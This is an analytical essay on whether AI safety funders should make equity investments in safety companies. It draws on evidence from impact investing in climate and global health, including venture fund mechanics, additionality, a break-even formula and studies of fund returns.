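# What AI safety funders can learn from impact investing in climate and global health

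## Impact investing and the choice facing AI safety funders

Impact investing means putting money into companies, loans or funds with the aim of producing a measurable social or environmental benefit as well as a financial return. Foundations, development banks, pension funds and wealthy families do it, and some of them have used it against poverty, disease and climate change for about twenty-five years. AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence, from everyday failures to a loss of human control. Funders have mostly supported this work through grants to nonprofits and universities, but a growing number of AI safety companies now look for investors. These are for-profit firms whose main product or research is meant to reduce harm from AI. AI safety donors now have to decide whether buying shares in them is a good use of charitable money.

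Climate and global health investors faced that decision earlier, and some of them published their results. Understanding those results requires some knowledge of how private funds work and how their managers measure performance.

### How a venture fund works

Investors usually buy stakes in young companies through a venture fund, a partnership with a fixed life, normally ten years with an option to extend by one or two. General partners manage the fund and choose the companies. Limited partners supply nearly all of the money but don't help choose the companies. The limited partners' trade body, the Institutional Limited Partners Association (ILPA), has more than 600 member institutions, made up of public and corporate pension funds, endowments, foundations, family offices, insurers and sovereign wealth funds, according to its *Impact Investing* (2026).

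Limited partners commit money to a fund at the start, and its managers draw it down over the first few years as they find companies to invest in. The managers spend the rest of the fund's ten-year life helping those companies and then selling them. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so a fund generally gets cash only at an exit, when a larger company buys the business or it lists on a stock exchange. Managers typically charge about 2% of the fund each year and keep 20% of any profit.

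A hypothetical fund raises $100 million from its limited partners. Fees over ten years take $20 million, and the managers invest the other $80 million in twenty companies at $4 million each. Twelve companies return nothing, and seven return $65 million between them. One grows very large and returns $160 million, forty times what the fund paid. The total proceeds are $225 million, for a profit of $125 million. The managers keep $25 million of that profit, and the limited partners receive $200 million. Without the one large success, the limited partners would have got back only $65 million of their $100 million.

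That lopsided pattern is typical of venture capital. A shareholder can lose no more than the purchase price, but a single success can repay it many times over, so managers look for companies that could become enormous and accept that most will disappoint. A firm that will never be large can therefore be useful and solvent but still a poor venture investment. Some grantmakers reason similarly about speculative projects. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the fund expects most of its grants to yield little and an occasional "home run" to justify the portfolio.

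Two numbers summarise a fund's performance. The multiple on invested capital is the money returned, plus the estimated value of whatever the fund still holds, divided by the money invested. Here it is 200 / 100, or 2.0x; a multiple of 1.0x would mean breaking even. The internal rate of return (IRR) is the yearly discount rate at which payments in and payments out have the same present value. If the limited partners paid everything on the first day and received everything at the end of year ten, the IRR is the r that solves 100 × (1 + r)^10 = 200, which is about 7.2%. If the same $200 million arrived after five years, the multiple would still be 2.0x but the IRR would be 14.9%. Real funds have dozens of payments, and the calculation discounts each one according to its date. Until the last holding is sold, both numbers depend partly on the managers' estimates of what the unsold holdings are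 worth.

### From grants to market-rate investments

Grants and investments form a single scale, ordered by how much money the funder expects to get back. A funder expects nothing back from a grant and expects a market-rate investment to earn as much as it could get elsewhere for the same risk. Investments between these two ends are concessionary, meaning the funder accepts a lower expected return for the sake of impact.

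Kevin Starr runs the Mulago Foundation, which funds anti-poverty and conservation work. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review in December 2025, he described Mulago's funding at several points on the scale. Mulago gave Hello Tractor, a platform through which African smallholders hire tractors, $200,000 in early grants and later a cheap $300,000 loan. The company now serves 2.5 million farmers and is repaying on schedule. Mulago also gave Pula, a Kenyan company that designs crop insurance, a $50,000 grant in 2012. In 2018 it provided $300,000 of convertible debt, a loan that can turn into shares. The loan converted, and the stake grew to six times the investment. Mulago has sold $400,000 worth of shares and still owns 2% of the company.

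A deal is concessionary because of the odds the funder accepts beforehand, so it can still make a profit, as the loan to Pula has. So far, though, the funder has received only about 1.3 times the loan in cash, and the rest of the sixfold gain is an estimate until somebody buys the shares.

### How the industry grew, and a complaint about it

Foundations started impact investing. The Ford Foundation began making charitable loans and guarantees in 1968, and a 1969 US tax law gave such deals a legal category, the program-related investment (PRI). A private foundation makes a PRI mainly for a charitable purpose and may count it towards its required payout. The phrase "impact investing" came out of a meeting the Rockefeller Foundation held in 2007. A trade association, the Global Impact Investing Network (GIIN), was founded in 2009, and larger institutions then brought much larger sums.

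The GIIN estimated the impact investing market at $1.164 trillion in 2022 and $1.571 trillion in 2024 (*New Estimate Sizes the Impact Investing Market at $1.571 Trillion USD*). *State and Size of the Impact Investing Market 2026* (Walsh, Altshuler and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest estimate, $1.76 trillion managed by more than 3,000 organisations. By these estimates, the market has grown roughly 6% a year since 2024.

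These totals are too uncertain to rely on heavily. ImpactAlpha's *And the size of the impact investing market is $1.5 trillion…ish* (2024) notes that the GIIN itself cautions against comparing its figures from different years. *Growing Impact* (2020), from the World Bank's private-sector arm, the IFC, used a different method and estimated that impact investing could total up to $2.1 trillion in private markets alone. But it found that investors clearly measured the impact of only $505 billion, about a quarter.

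The market's composition is more informative than its size. Among the 331 organisations that Walsh and colleagues surveyed, 28% held 93% of the assets; the median investor managed $162 million, while the mean was $1.4 billion. Investors seek market-rate returns, adjusted for risk, on most of the capital. In the survey, 91% of investors were satisfied with their impact and 71% with their financial performance, but these figures measure little beyond satisfaction.

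Starr thinks this market has lost its purpose, which was to fill the space between philanthropy and commercial investing. That space is now mostly empty because investors still intend to do good but no longer make financial concessions. His colleague Hughes-Smith (2025), in *There's No Such Thing As Impact Investing*, described what remains as "good intentions in search of market rates of return". The places that most need new businesses are poor for reasons that also make businesses there risky and slow to grow, so somebody has to accept worse financial terms. Starr would abolish the category, call concessionary money philanthropy, and let commercial investors pursue profit without claiming to do more.

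Starr had been more hopeful in *The Trouble With Impact Investing* (2012), which reported three good deals and more on the way, and blamed the execution rather than the idea. Others in the field have since reached a view much like his later one. The DRK Foundation observed that local investments outside housing had not delivered both full market returns and high social returns, and commonly needed large tax subsidies or philanthropic cover for losses. A reply to Starr in ImpactAlpha's *Beyond the myth of impact investing* called his essay "a necessary intervention".

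The GIIN's survey confirms that most impact capital is invested for market-rate returns, but it doesn't show whether this money replaced concessionary capital or was added to it. Concessionary capital's share could shrink even as its total grew. Starr, an experienced funder, says the total has dwindled in Sub-Saharan Africa, but he bases this on what people working there have seen rather than on a count of deals.

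### Who funds AI safety in late 2026

AI safety has hardly any middle ground to lose. It has a few very large grantmakers and a younger, smaller group of investors.

The largest grantmaker by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Its biggest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The figures for other funders below come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which warns that many are best guesses and that some money is counted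 twice when it passes from one funder to another.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly Moskovitz and Tuna's money | $351m | over $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with funds of its own | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit that grants and invests | $30m | $100m |
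| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds with the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35m | $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | $10m | $20m |
| Lightcone Commons | New fund with several donors | $0 | $20m |
| Manifund | Open platform for fast grants | $6m | $6m |

The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation's chair, Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over a year across all programmes, including medical research, jobs and community grants. Only part of that will go to "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity and children's use of AI as well as model safety.

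The investors work with smaller sums. Juniper Ventures, a San Francisco firm that invests only in AI assurance (tools for checking that AI systems are safe and secure), launched its first fund in 2024 and is now raising its second. DNV, a Norwegian certification company, put in $2.5 million. The Safe AI Fund, run by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up school Y Combinator, makes first investments of $100,000, according to McKay's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*. Each investment gives the fund a right to shares at a later round, at a company valuation of no more than $10 million, so it should secure about 1% of the company or more before later investors dilute the stake. Mozilla's $35 million venture fund has made some 55 investments in what it considers safe and inclusive AI. The philanthropic group Omidyar Network is preparing a vehicle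 for investing in assurance and safety technology, according to Mozilla Ventures' *(Human) agents of impact are shaping the algorithm for ‘good AI’*.

Some organisations combine grants with investments. Macroscopic does both, and its past holdings include early stakes in Anthropic, though investing in a frontier AI developer differs from backing a safety company. Donors on Manifund can use charitable money to buy shares in Seldon Labs, an accelerator for AI security start-ups, and any returns go back to their giving accounts.

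The companies themselves fall into a few types:

- **Testing.** Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models.
- **Interpretability.** Goodfire studies how neural networks work internally, so that engineers can understand and edit them.
- **Insurance and standards.** The AI Underwriting Company writes insurance standards for AI agents.
- **Hardware verification.** Lucid Computing proves cryptographically where an AI model is running.
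- **Security and identity.** Chimera Cybersecurity defends small businesses from attacks, and Alien Labs verifies the identity of people and AI agents.

It isn't always clear what counts as an AI safety investment. According to MATS's *Juniper Ventures*, Juniper is looking for founders in areas ranging from evaluations and guardrails to energy and physical networking, but a company in energy or networking could just as easily speed AI up as make it safer.

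Goodfire shows how far such a company can get with commercial money. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a $150 million funding round at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital, a commercial firm, led the round, and Juniper took part alongside several large venture investors. The amount raised nearly equals Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. However, the valuation reflects the price investors paid in this round, and Goodfire has not yet had an exit.

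### Invest, grant or pay for demand

In 2024, advocates of safety start-ups argued that companies can raise money that nonprofits cannot. They also argued that paying customers show a team whether its work is useful, which is hard to learn when the goal is as large as solving alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend). They expected successful founders to become the field's next donors and investors. They thought most of these companies would fail, but that the few successes would justify the rest.

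Critics replied that founders might end up building whatever pleased investors, or methods that work on today's models but fail on stronger ones. One likely exit is a sale to a leading AI developer, which gives a company reason to keep its discoveries secret. A less prominent objection was that founders who accept as much risk as a fund cannot spread it over twenty companies, as the fund can.

In 2024, money was scarcer, so access to investors' capital was a strong argument for backing companies. The team launching the Transformative AI Fund thinks the shortage is now of organisations. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI fortunes could add $37–100 billion a year to intended giving. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* thought this could be a radical overestimate, since even the wealthy have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year, but that it could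 equally be a radical underestimate. If giving grows by anything like that much, the reason to back a company will be that a company does the job better, and the hope of getting the money back will matter less. Timing also makes getting the money back less important, because a ten-year fund that opens in 2026 closes around 2036, while Coefficient Giving is planning for the possibility that AI transforms the world within a few years.

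Customers may not want the most important work, either. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston compares AI safety with cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that helped the internet economy grow, and insists that safety companies must become profitable. Yet he concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to resolve the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems that threaten human existence. That is a significant admission from someone who runs a safety fund, since concern about those dangers draws many donors to the field.

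The type of work does not dictate the type of funding either. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had chosen four outside groups to assess its models and safeguards from the inside. Of these, Apollo Research and Goodfire have taken venture money, while METR and Transluce are nonprofits.

A donor with $10 million has three ways to use it. Buying shares in a safety company might return the money to be spent again, and might give the donor some say in how the company behaves. A grant can pay for research that no customer would buy, but the donor doesn't get the money back. The donor can also create demand, for example by covering the cost of independent safety tests for AI developers or by making a binding promise to buy a tool that nobody has built yet. That would bring revenue to whichever company or nonprofit does the work, but the donor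 has to be able to specify in advance what counts as a good test or a working tool. The three options are best compared on additionality, the part of the benefit that would not have happened without this donor.

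## Additionality: what the investor changes

A donor who buys shares in a safety company adds nothing to the good it does if somebody else would have bought them on the same terms. Paul Brest and Kelly Born's *Unpacking the Impact in Impact Investing*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, distinguishes additionality, or investor impact, from enterprise impact, which is the good or harm a company does regardless of who finances it. On their account, an investment has impact only if it increases the quantity or quality of the company's social results beyond what they would otherwise have been.

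Enterprise impact comes first, because an investor can't add to a benefit that doesn't exist. It is also easy to overstate. Brest and Born give the example of a company that makes bed nets. The company can count the nets it distributes, but its impact depends on whether they reduce malaria. If cases fall, a vaccination campaign in the same region might be the cause. The company's subsidised nets may also have displaced nets that the government or an unsubsidised firm would have supplied. An AI testing company has the same problem. It can count the models it has tested, but the benefit depends on whether developers fix the flaws it finds, and on whether they would have found those flaws anyway.

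Even when the company passes, the investor may not. Brest, in a later article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, compared an investor without additionality to a child playing with a toy dashboard. Telecommunications companies do enormous good, he wrote, but buying millions of AT&T shares won't connect one extra phone user, because the money goes to another shareholder. He proposed traffic-light labels for investment products:

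- **Green** for concessionary investments, and for market-rate ones that plainly reach companies short of capital or come with unusual and significant help.
- **Red** for most listed shares, and for companies that appeal just as much to commercial investors, unless the impact investor uses its votes to change the company.
- **Yellow** for the large area in between, mainly venture capital and private equity, where the answer depends on how much commercial money the company already attracts.

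Most AI safety companies would start in the yellow band.

Some impact investors think this standard is too strict. Choi, replying to Brest and Born, argued that mainstream investors do some good whenever they move money from harmful or neutral companies to beneficial ones, even if concessionary investors do more. Wood objected to Brest and Born's description of public stock markets as "essentially perfect" and pointed out that shareholders can press companies to change. Choi's argument is persuasive for capital as a whole, since founders start more companies of the kind investors want to fund. It is much less useful to a single donor deciding whether to write a $1 million cheque.

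### The argument for donating instead

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, made additionality part of a general argument against most impact investing. Founders Pledge's *Impact investing report* (2018), by Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead, rests on three premises:

1. The company must do good that would not have happened without it.
2. The investor's money must not displace money from somebody else.
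3. The result must beat what the same money could do as a donation.

Ordinary investors can ignore additionality. If a solar company earns $100 million, its shareholders don't care whether an identical company would have appeared a week later. For an impact investor, the identical company would wipe out most of the benefit of investing. Hillebrandt and Halstead add that making a profit and having a social impact are both hard, so few businesses will do both well. They expect the best candidates to serve very poor customers or to benefit people who aren't customers. AI safety companies could do the latter, since a safer model protects people who never paid for the safety work. However, it is also hard to predict which grants will work, so the difficulty of finding good companies is more a reason to select carefully than a reason to donate instead.

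The argument rests mainly on displacement, which occurs when an investor takes a place that someone else would have filled. An investor who seeks a market-rate return competes with people who want the same return and don't care about impact, and any of them could have made the investment instead. Accepting a lower return removes those competitors but leaves other impact investors who would accept it too. Founders Pledge sees more room for additionality in venture and angel investing (individuals backing very young companies), because fewer people know about each deal, but warns that displacement is still a fundamental concern.

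An impact investment has to do more good than donating the money would. A donor could give the money away now, or invest it purely for profit and give away the proceeds later. Hillebrandt and Halstead's *Donating effectively is usually better than Impact Investing* estimates that donations were probably more than ten times as effective as the investments of Acumen, a leading impact investor that backs companies serving poor people. This estimate compares carefully chosen charities with a single investor whose impact figures Hillebrandt and Halstead considered incomplete. It is a reason to make the comparison each time, but the factor of ten can't be applied to AI safety, where nobody has comparable estimates for either the grants or the companies.

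The report concludes that impact investing might be the best choice for people who work on an important problem that other investors neglect, do venture or angel investing, accept a financial sacrifice, and know enough to pick promising companies reliably. It gives the example of a company with a revolutionary meat substitute that is close to financial viability but that other investors have for some reason ignored.

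### Replies, and a softer conclusion

Some readers who discussed the report online objected that investors can get their money back and use it again. The reader who put this most clearly suspected that donating would still do more good, but couldn't find the calculation in the report. Others argued that more capital for useful industries lets founders experiment until they find business models that work, and that charitable money can attract commercial investors who would otherwise stay away. Another objection was that the report grouped trillions of dollars in lightly screened share funds with a much smaller pool of money for social enterprises, although most donors were asking about social enterprises.

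Several readers thought that investors influence listed companies mainly by sending signals and engaging with managers, and only rarely by moving share prices. In reply, one author cited Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which gave up about $2 billion by excluding tobacco. He thought spending that sum on anti-smoking campaigns would have hurt the industry more. This is an argument against symbolic divestment, but it doesn't apply to an investor who can get a young company to behave differently at little cost.

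Founders Pledge later softened the report's summary, after an article in Vox used the report to criticise impact investing more harshly than it thought justified. In his talk *Is impact investing impactful?*, Halstead (2019) said that general claims were hard to make because the answer "depends on each concrete case". He could imagine investments that did more good than donations, and the reverse. He suggested that much of the money spent on animal advocacy thirty years earlier might have done more good in research on meat alternatives, though that field had become crowded by 2019. He still favoured nonprofits for public goods, such as research that nobody has a private reason to pay for. Founders Pledge says its overall views haven't changed since 2018.

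Halstead's meat example is useful for AI safety because it shows that additionality depends on when an investor invests. The same kind of company can be neglected in one decade and overfunded in the next, and in AI the change may take only a year or two.

### How an investor can add something

*The three pathways to impact investing additionality* (Brown, 2025) sorts an investor's possible contributions into sacrifice, savvy and support. Brown is head of research at Wharton's Impact Investing Research Lab.

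Sacrifice means accepting terms that ordinary investors would refuse. The Barra Foundation lends to community projects at interest rates often below 3%. Brest and Born list other concessions: guaranteeing a loan, agreeing to be repaid after other creditors, waiting longer for an exit, or letting the company use the money flexibly. They consider concessionary money additional almost by definition, provided that the company can put more capital to good use. Brown also thinks sacrifice is often the most reliable basis for claiming additionality. But a subsidy can keep an inefficient company alive or help it undercut a better one. And if the donor pays more than others would have paid for the same shares, part of the sacrifice benefits the founders and earlier shareholders, who give up less of the company for the same money.

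Savvy means finding a good deal that others have missed. This is the only one of Brown's routes that explains how an investor could provide missing capital and still expect a full market return. Brest and Born describe several reasons why commercial investors might overlook such a deal:

- They may know little about the company or its market.
- They may assume that any business with a social purpose will lose money.
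- Their rules may not allow a long enough wait.
- The deal may be too small to justify the cost of investigating it.
- The country may lack buyers for the shares or reliable courts.

A manager at Equilibrium Capital summed up the claim to better insight as "I see something that you don't see." Such claims are hard to check. Brown knows of no rigorous evidence on how often impact investors have better insight, or how often enthusiasm for a cause leads them to overvalue a company.

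*Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) compared real venture portfolios with simulated ones that had the same size, timing, geography and mix of sectors, but whose companies were chosen at random. The real portfolios were no more likely to contain very large successes, and showed at most weak signs of avoiding losses. The test can't show whether investors are good at choosing sectors or when to invest, since the simulation copied those choices. But the results suggest that donors should be skeptical of fund managers who claim to spot winners. A specialist in AI safety may well know which research is useful and so choose better companies, but that doesn't mean other investors have overlooked those companies' shares.

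An investor's support counts only if it changes what the company does, pushing it towards more impact than a profit-seeking owner would want. Helping it recruit a sales director doesn't count, because any investor would do that. Brest and Born describe Vox Capital, a Brazilian fund that held a board seat at Sautil, a company that sells employers information about free public health benefits. Sautil could earn more from employers with well-paid staff, so Vox tied its own share of the fund's profits partly to how many poor workers the company served. In another case, the Skoll Foundation encouraged Embrace, which makes infant warmers, to split into a charity that distributes them in the poorest places and a business that sells them to paying customers. The business then raised $5 million from profit-seeking investors.

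An AI safety investor could bargain for comparable terms, such as a commitment to publish research on dangerous behaviour in models. But this kind of influence usually requires a large stake, and managers or other investors may resist anything that threatens growth or a later sale.

### A break-even calculation

A donor considering a sacrifice can work out how likely displacement has to be before a grant becomes the better choice. Suppose the donor can invest $1 million in a safety company and expects $0.9 million back, when other investments of the same risk and length would return 1.5x. Getting $0.9 million on the same date from those other investments would take only 0.9 / 1.5 = $0.6 million today, so the sacrifice is worth $0.4 million today.

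That gives the donor two plans of equal cost:

- Invest the whole $1 million in the company, and expect to end up with $0.9 million.
- Grant $0.4 million to a nonprofit, put $0.6 million into ordinary investments, and expect to end up with $0.9 million.

Let p be the chance that the company would otherwise have gone without the money. Assume that a dollar does as much good in the company as in the nonprofit, and that the nonprofit would certainly not have received the grant from anyone else. The investment then pays for p × $1 million of extra work on average, and the grant pays for $0.4 million, so investing is better only if p is above 40%.

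The general condition is

p > a × k × (1 − m/M)

where m is the company's expected multiple, M is the market multiple, a is the chance that the grant is additional, and k is the good done by a grant dollar divided by the good done by a dollar of extra money in the company. The example sets both a and k to 1. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Chance of missing money needed for investing to win |
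|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Company expected to return 1.2x | 20% |
| Company expected to return 0.3x | 80% |
| Market would return 2.0x | 55% |
| Grant has only a 50% chance of being additional | 20% |
| Grant dollar does twice as much good | 80% |
| Grant dollar does three times as much good | 120%, so investing can't win |

The relative value of the work matters as much as the return. If, using the Founders Pledge factor, the nonprofit's work were ten times as valuable as the company's, the donor would need an expected return of more than 1.35x to do better by investing, even with no displacement. If the company's work were twice as valuable as the nonprofit's, a 20% chance that the company would not otherwise have raised the money would be enough to justify investing.

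Grants displace other money too, which is why the formula includes *a*. Funders sometimes hold back, hoping another will pay. Often, a project would still get funded without a particular grant, but later. Timaeus, a research group studying how neural networks develop during training, received $143,000 through Manifund in August 2023 and $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that autumn. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, said the early money let the work start months sooner. A donor can account for delay in the same way when investing in a company. If other investors would certainly have arrived six months later, and those six months are worth a quarter of the project's total benefit, the investment is worth as much as one with a 25% chance that nobody else would ever have provided the money. That is below the 40% required in the original example.

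The calculation also assumes that money returned later is as useful as money today, after allowing for what it could have earned. Many AI safety donors would dispute this because they expect the most important decisions to be made within a few years. Suppose money invested now and given away at the end of the fund does only half as much good as the same money given away today. The donor's best alternative is then to grant the full $1 million now. The returned money, worth $0.6 million before this adjustment, counts for only $0.3 million, so p must exceed 70%.

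Donors will rarely know any of these numbers precisely. Raising the estimated return from 0.9x to 1.1x lowers the threshold from 40% to about 27%, and few people can tell the two apart in a young company. The numbers are also related. A company likely to return 1.5x will attract other investors, so p will be low, while a company likely to return 0.3x will deter them but cost the donor far more. The best opportunities are companies whose prospects are only slightly worse than the market's, and which commercial investors avoid for some other reason, such as the deal's small size.

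### Do impact investors choose different deals?

*What Do Impact Investors Do Differently?* (Cole, Jeng and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on displacement. The researchers read the websites of 2,747 candidate impact investors and identified 277 with a real social focus. These 277 had funded 6,066 companies, of which 2,949 had raised money only from impact investors and 3,117 had also raised it from traditional ones. The comparison group was 204,640 companies with only traditional investors.

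Impact investors more often than traditional investors backed companies in poorer and less densely populated areas, and companies that were among the first in their industry. Companies with only impact investors took about 16 months longer to reach an exit and were 6.6 percentage points (about 40%) less likely to reach one. Companies with both kinds of investor reached exits about as often as those with only traditional backing.

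But impact investors can choose unusual companies without supplying money that those companies couldn't have raised elsewhere. Cole and colleagues found that 60% of the impact investors' funding rounds included at least one traditional investor, which they took as a sign that traditional investors could have filled the round. Only about 7% of the impact investors never shared a round with a traditional one. They then used a network analysis to allow for occasional partners who don't behave like typical commercial investors, and judged that about 12% of impact investors were making investments that the traditional market would not have funded.

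Rittenberg criticised this reasoning in an analysis for SSTI, a US organisation for technology-based economic development whose members include some of the investors in the sample. An impact investor might have found the company first, led the round or persuaded the others to join. To test for lasting influence, Cole and colleagues had checked whether traditional investors changed their habits after an impact investor they had worked with raised a new fund. They found no significant change. Rittenberg noted that the test tracked only whether these investors moved towards poorer and less populated areas, so it would miss an investor who became more patient or backed a newer technology.

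The criticism is fair, and the error could also go the other way, because a round with no traditional investor might have attracted one if the impact investors had stayed out. The 12% is also a share of investors, so it can't be used as p in the break-even formula, which concerns one company's money. It still makes a high p a poor starting assumption. A donor who believes a deal clears the 40% threshold should be able to explain how it differs from the typical impact investment.

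*Impact Investing and Worker Outcomes* (Lerner, Lithell and Phillips, 2023) supports the finding that impact investors choose different companies. It uses confidential US Census records to match each impact-backed company with up to five venture-backed companies and up to five with neither kind of backing. Impact investors more often funded companies in areas with more poor and unemployed residents, and the companies they backed went on to hire more women, minority workers and people without much education. Their employment and payroll grew more slowly than those of the venture-backed companies. Lerner and colleagues take this as evidence that the investors' social goals are sincere. They don't claim that the investments caused the hiring, because the investors may have picked companies that already planned it.

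### Commercial money in AI safety companies

Displacement is a serious risk in AI safety because commercial investors are now putting large sums into the field. Goodfire raised $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic among the investors, less than a year after its founding (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). Its $150 million round followed less than a year later. In August 2026, Alice, which attacks AI models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere to expose their weaknesses, raised $140 million in a round led by the investment firm Apax Digital (Schwartz, 2026). &Truth, a new public benefit company that uses AI to prove software safe, raised $70 million in its first round, according to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*.

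Those four rounds add up to $410 million, more than Coefficient Giving's $351 million for all of 2025. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because companies also spend on sales and product development, and proving ordinary software correct is only partly AI safety work. Still, donors can no longer assume that a company with a safety product has few other sources of money.

Goodfire's latest funding round was a crowded deal. Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* (2026) lists five existing investors that invested again, including Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed, and new ones including DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt. A donor's $1 million would have been 0.7% of the round, and any of these investors could have supplied it. If there was a 2% chance that Goodfire would otherwise have gone without that money, the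 donor could justify accepting an expected return as low as 1.47x, compared with a market return of 1.5x. The donor would also have had no real influence, because the stake would have been only about 0.08% of the company.

Later events make it harder still to call Goodfire neglected. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times as the company tried to understand that summer's security breaches. The price under consideration was more than four times the February valuation. A donor who invested at the February price might make a large profit and could give it away. That would be investing to give, and the donor would deserve credit for the later grants rather than for Goodfire's research.

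The effect of an earlier investment needs a separate estimate. Juniper Ventures already held shares in Goodfire before the $150 million round, and its first investment may have mattered more than its latest. But large commercial funds backed Goodfire within a year of its founding, so a safety investor had only a short time to provide money the company couldn't have raised elsewhere.

A company that ordinary investors declined would be a better candidate, but such cases are hard to document because founders seldom publicise rejections. The size of a funding round is weak evidence of whether they happened. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* that the London company had raised $2.2 million from Tallinn's investment firm Metaplanet and from Frachtis. Sequent's tool, Alan, searches for mathematical proofs that software obeys its safety rules.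 Commercial investors may have turned Sequent down, or its founders may have needed little money and accepted an early offer from people they liked. &Truth raised more than thirty times as much for similar work, so commercial investors don't avoid the whole field.

Imagine that twenty commercial funds have refused to invest in a company of Sequent's size. A donor's $1 million would be nearly half of a $2.2 million round and could buy a board seat. Suppose the donor thinks there is an 80% chance that the company wouldn't otherwise get the money, and expects 0.6x back when the market would return 1.5x. The donor then sacrifices 60% of the investment. Investing beats a fully additional grant if each dollar in the company does more than three-quarters as much good as a grant dollar.

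If other funds have declined to invest in an AI safety company, the value of a donor's investment depends largely on why they declined. If they thought the company would stay solvent but never grow very large, their objection says little about how useful it would be, and the donor may have found a good opportunity. If they doubted that the technology would work, the donor should share the doubt, because a tool that fails won't make anyone safer. If they liked the technology but saw no customers for it, a grant for the same research might be simpler, and the results could be free for everyone to use. Before investing, a donor can ask the founders who declined and why, what other offers they have, and what work they would cut without the donor's money.

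## Financial returns compared with ordinary venture capital

To use the break-even condition, a donor needs to estimate how an investment's return compares with what the same money would earn elsewhere. Several studies have compared the returns of impact funds with those of ordinary venture funds. Impact funds have usually earned less, but the studies differ on how much of the gap remains after adjusting for risk.

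### The raw gap

Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021), in *Impact Investing*, compared 159 impact funds with 4,500 traditional venture and growth funds. All the funds opened between 1995 and 2014. They counted a fund as an impact fund only if its managers explicitly aimed for a social or environmental benefit as well as a profit, so investing in clean energy or healthcare did not by itself qualify a fund.

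The impact funds had an average IRR of 3.7%, compared with 11.6% for the traditional funds. The medians were much closer, at 6.4% and 7.4%. The averages differ so much partly because of the dot-com boom, when 22 traditional funds from the late 1990s earned more than 100% a year. Only 14 of the impact funds opened between 1995 and 1999.

The two groups also invested in different industries and regions. Information technology was a focus for 45% of the traditional funds and 6% of the impact funds, while Africa was a focus for 2% of the traditional funds and 23% of the impact funds. Barber and colleagues therefore used a regression to compare funds that opened in the same year and were similar in size, region, industry and position in their managers' series of funds. This reduced the average gap from 7.9 percentage points a year to 4.7, and finer controls gave gaps between 4.7 and 5.4. The boom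 doesn't explain the whole gap, since the results were similar for funds opened from 2000 onwards. But the estimate of 4.7 points has a standard error of 2.3, so the true gap could plausibly be close to zero or as large as nine points.

Kovner and Lerner (2015) studied 28 American venture funds that invest in poor communities. According to Barber and colleagues' summary, these funds backed younger companies in less fashionable industries and had fewer successful exits, which may be one reason for the gap in returns. One large success can pay for a whole venture portfolio, so missing a few exits could lower IRR by several percentage points.

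### What 4.7 points a year costs

Small differences in annual returns compound over the life of a fund. If $100 million grows at 15% a year for ten years, it becomes about $405 million. At 10.3%, it becomes about $267 million, which is 34% less.

If a grant is certain to be additional and does as much good per dollar as the investment (a and k both 1), the break-even condition requires more than a 34% chance that the company would otherwise have gone without the money.

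This overstates the cost for a typical fund, which doesn't keep all the money invested for ten years. If the average dollar stays invested for five years, $100 million becomes $201 million at 15% and $163 million at 10.3%. The threshold then falls to 19%.

### Did investors accept lower returns on purpose?

Investors may have accepted low returns in advance or been disappointed by them. To find out which, Barber and colleagues examined the choices investors made when they committed their money, before the funds' returns were known.

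The researchers borrowed a method from economic studies of how households choose an electricity supplier. If households often pick a local company even though it charges more, economists can use those choices to estimate how much extra households will pay for a local supplier. The researchers similarly estimated how much expected return investors would give up to invest in an impact fund.

They did this in three steps:

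1. They predicted the return of each new fund from information available when it was raising money, mainly the results of the same managers' earlier funds. For funds raising money in 1995, for example, they used the record of funds that opened between 1983 and 1990.
2. They recorded which of the funds on offer each year about 3,500 investors chose. These choices came to about 24,000 investments.
3. They estimated how much a higher predicted return raised the chance of an investment, and how much an impact goal raised it, holding constant such things as the fund's location and whether the investor already knew the managers.

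In simplified form, the model is

log-odds of investing = β × expected return + δ × impact + other factors

where "impact" is 1 for an impact fund and 0 for any other. The willingness to pay is δ/β. Suppose each extra percentage point of expected return adds 0.10 to the log-odds, and an impact goal adds 0.30. The goal then attracts investors as strongly as three extra points of return, so they are willing to give up three points a year for it.

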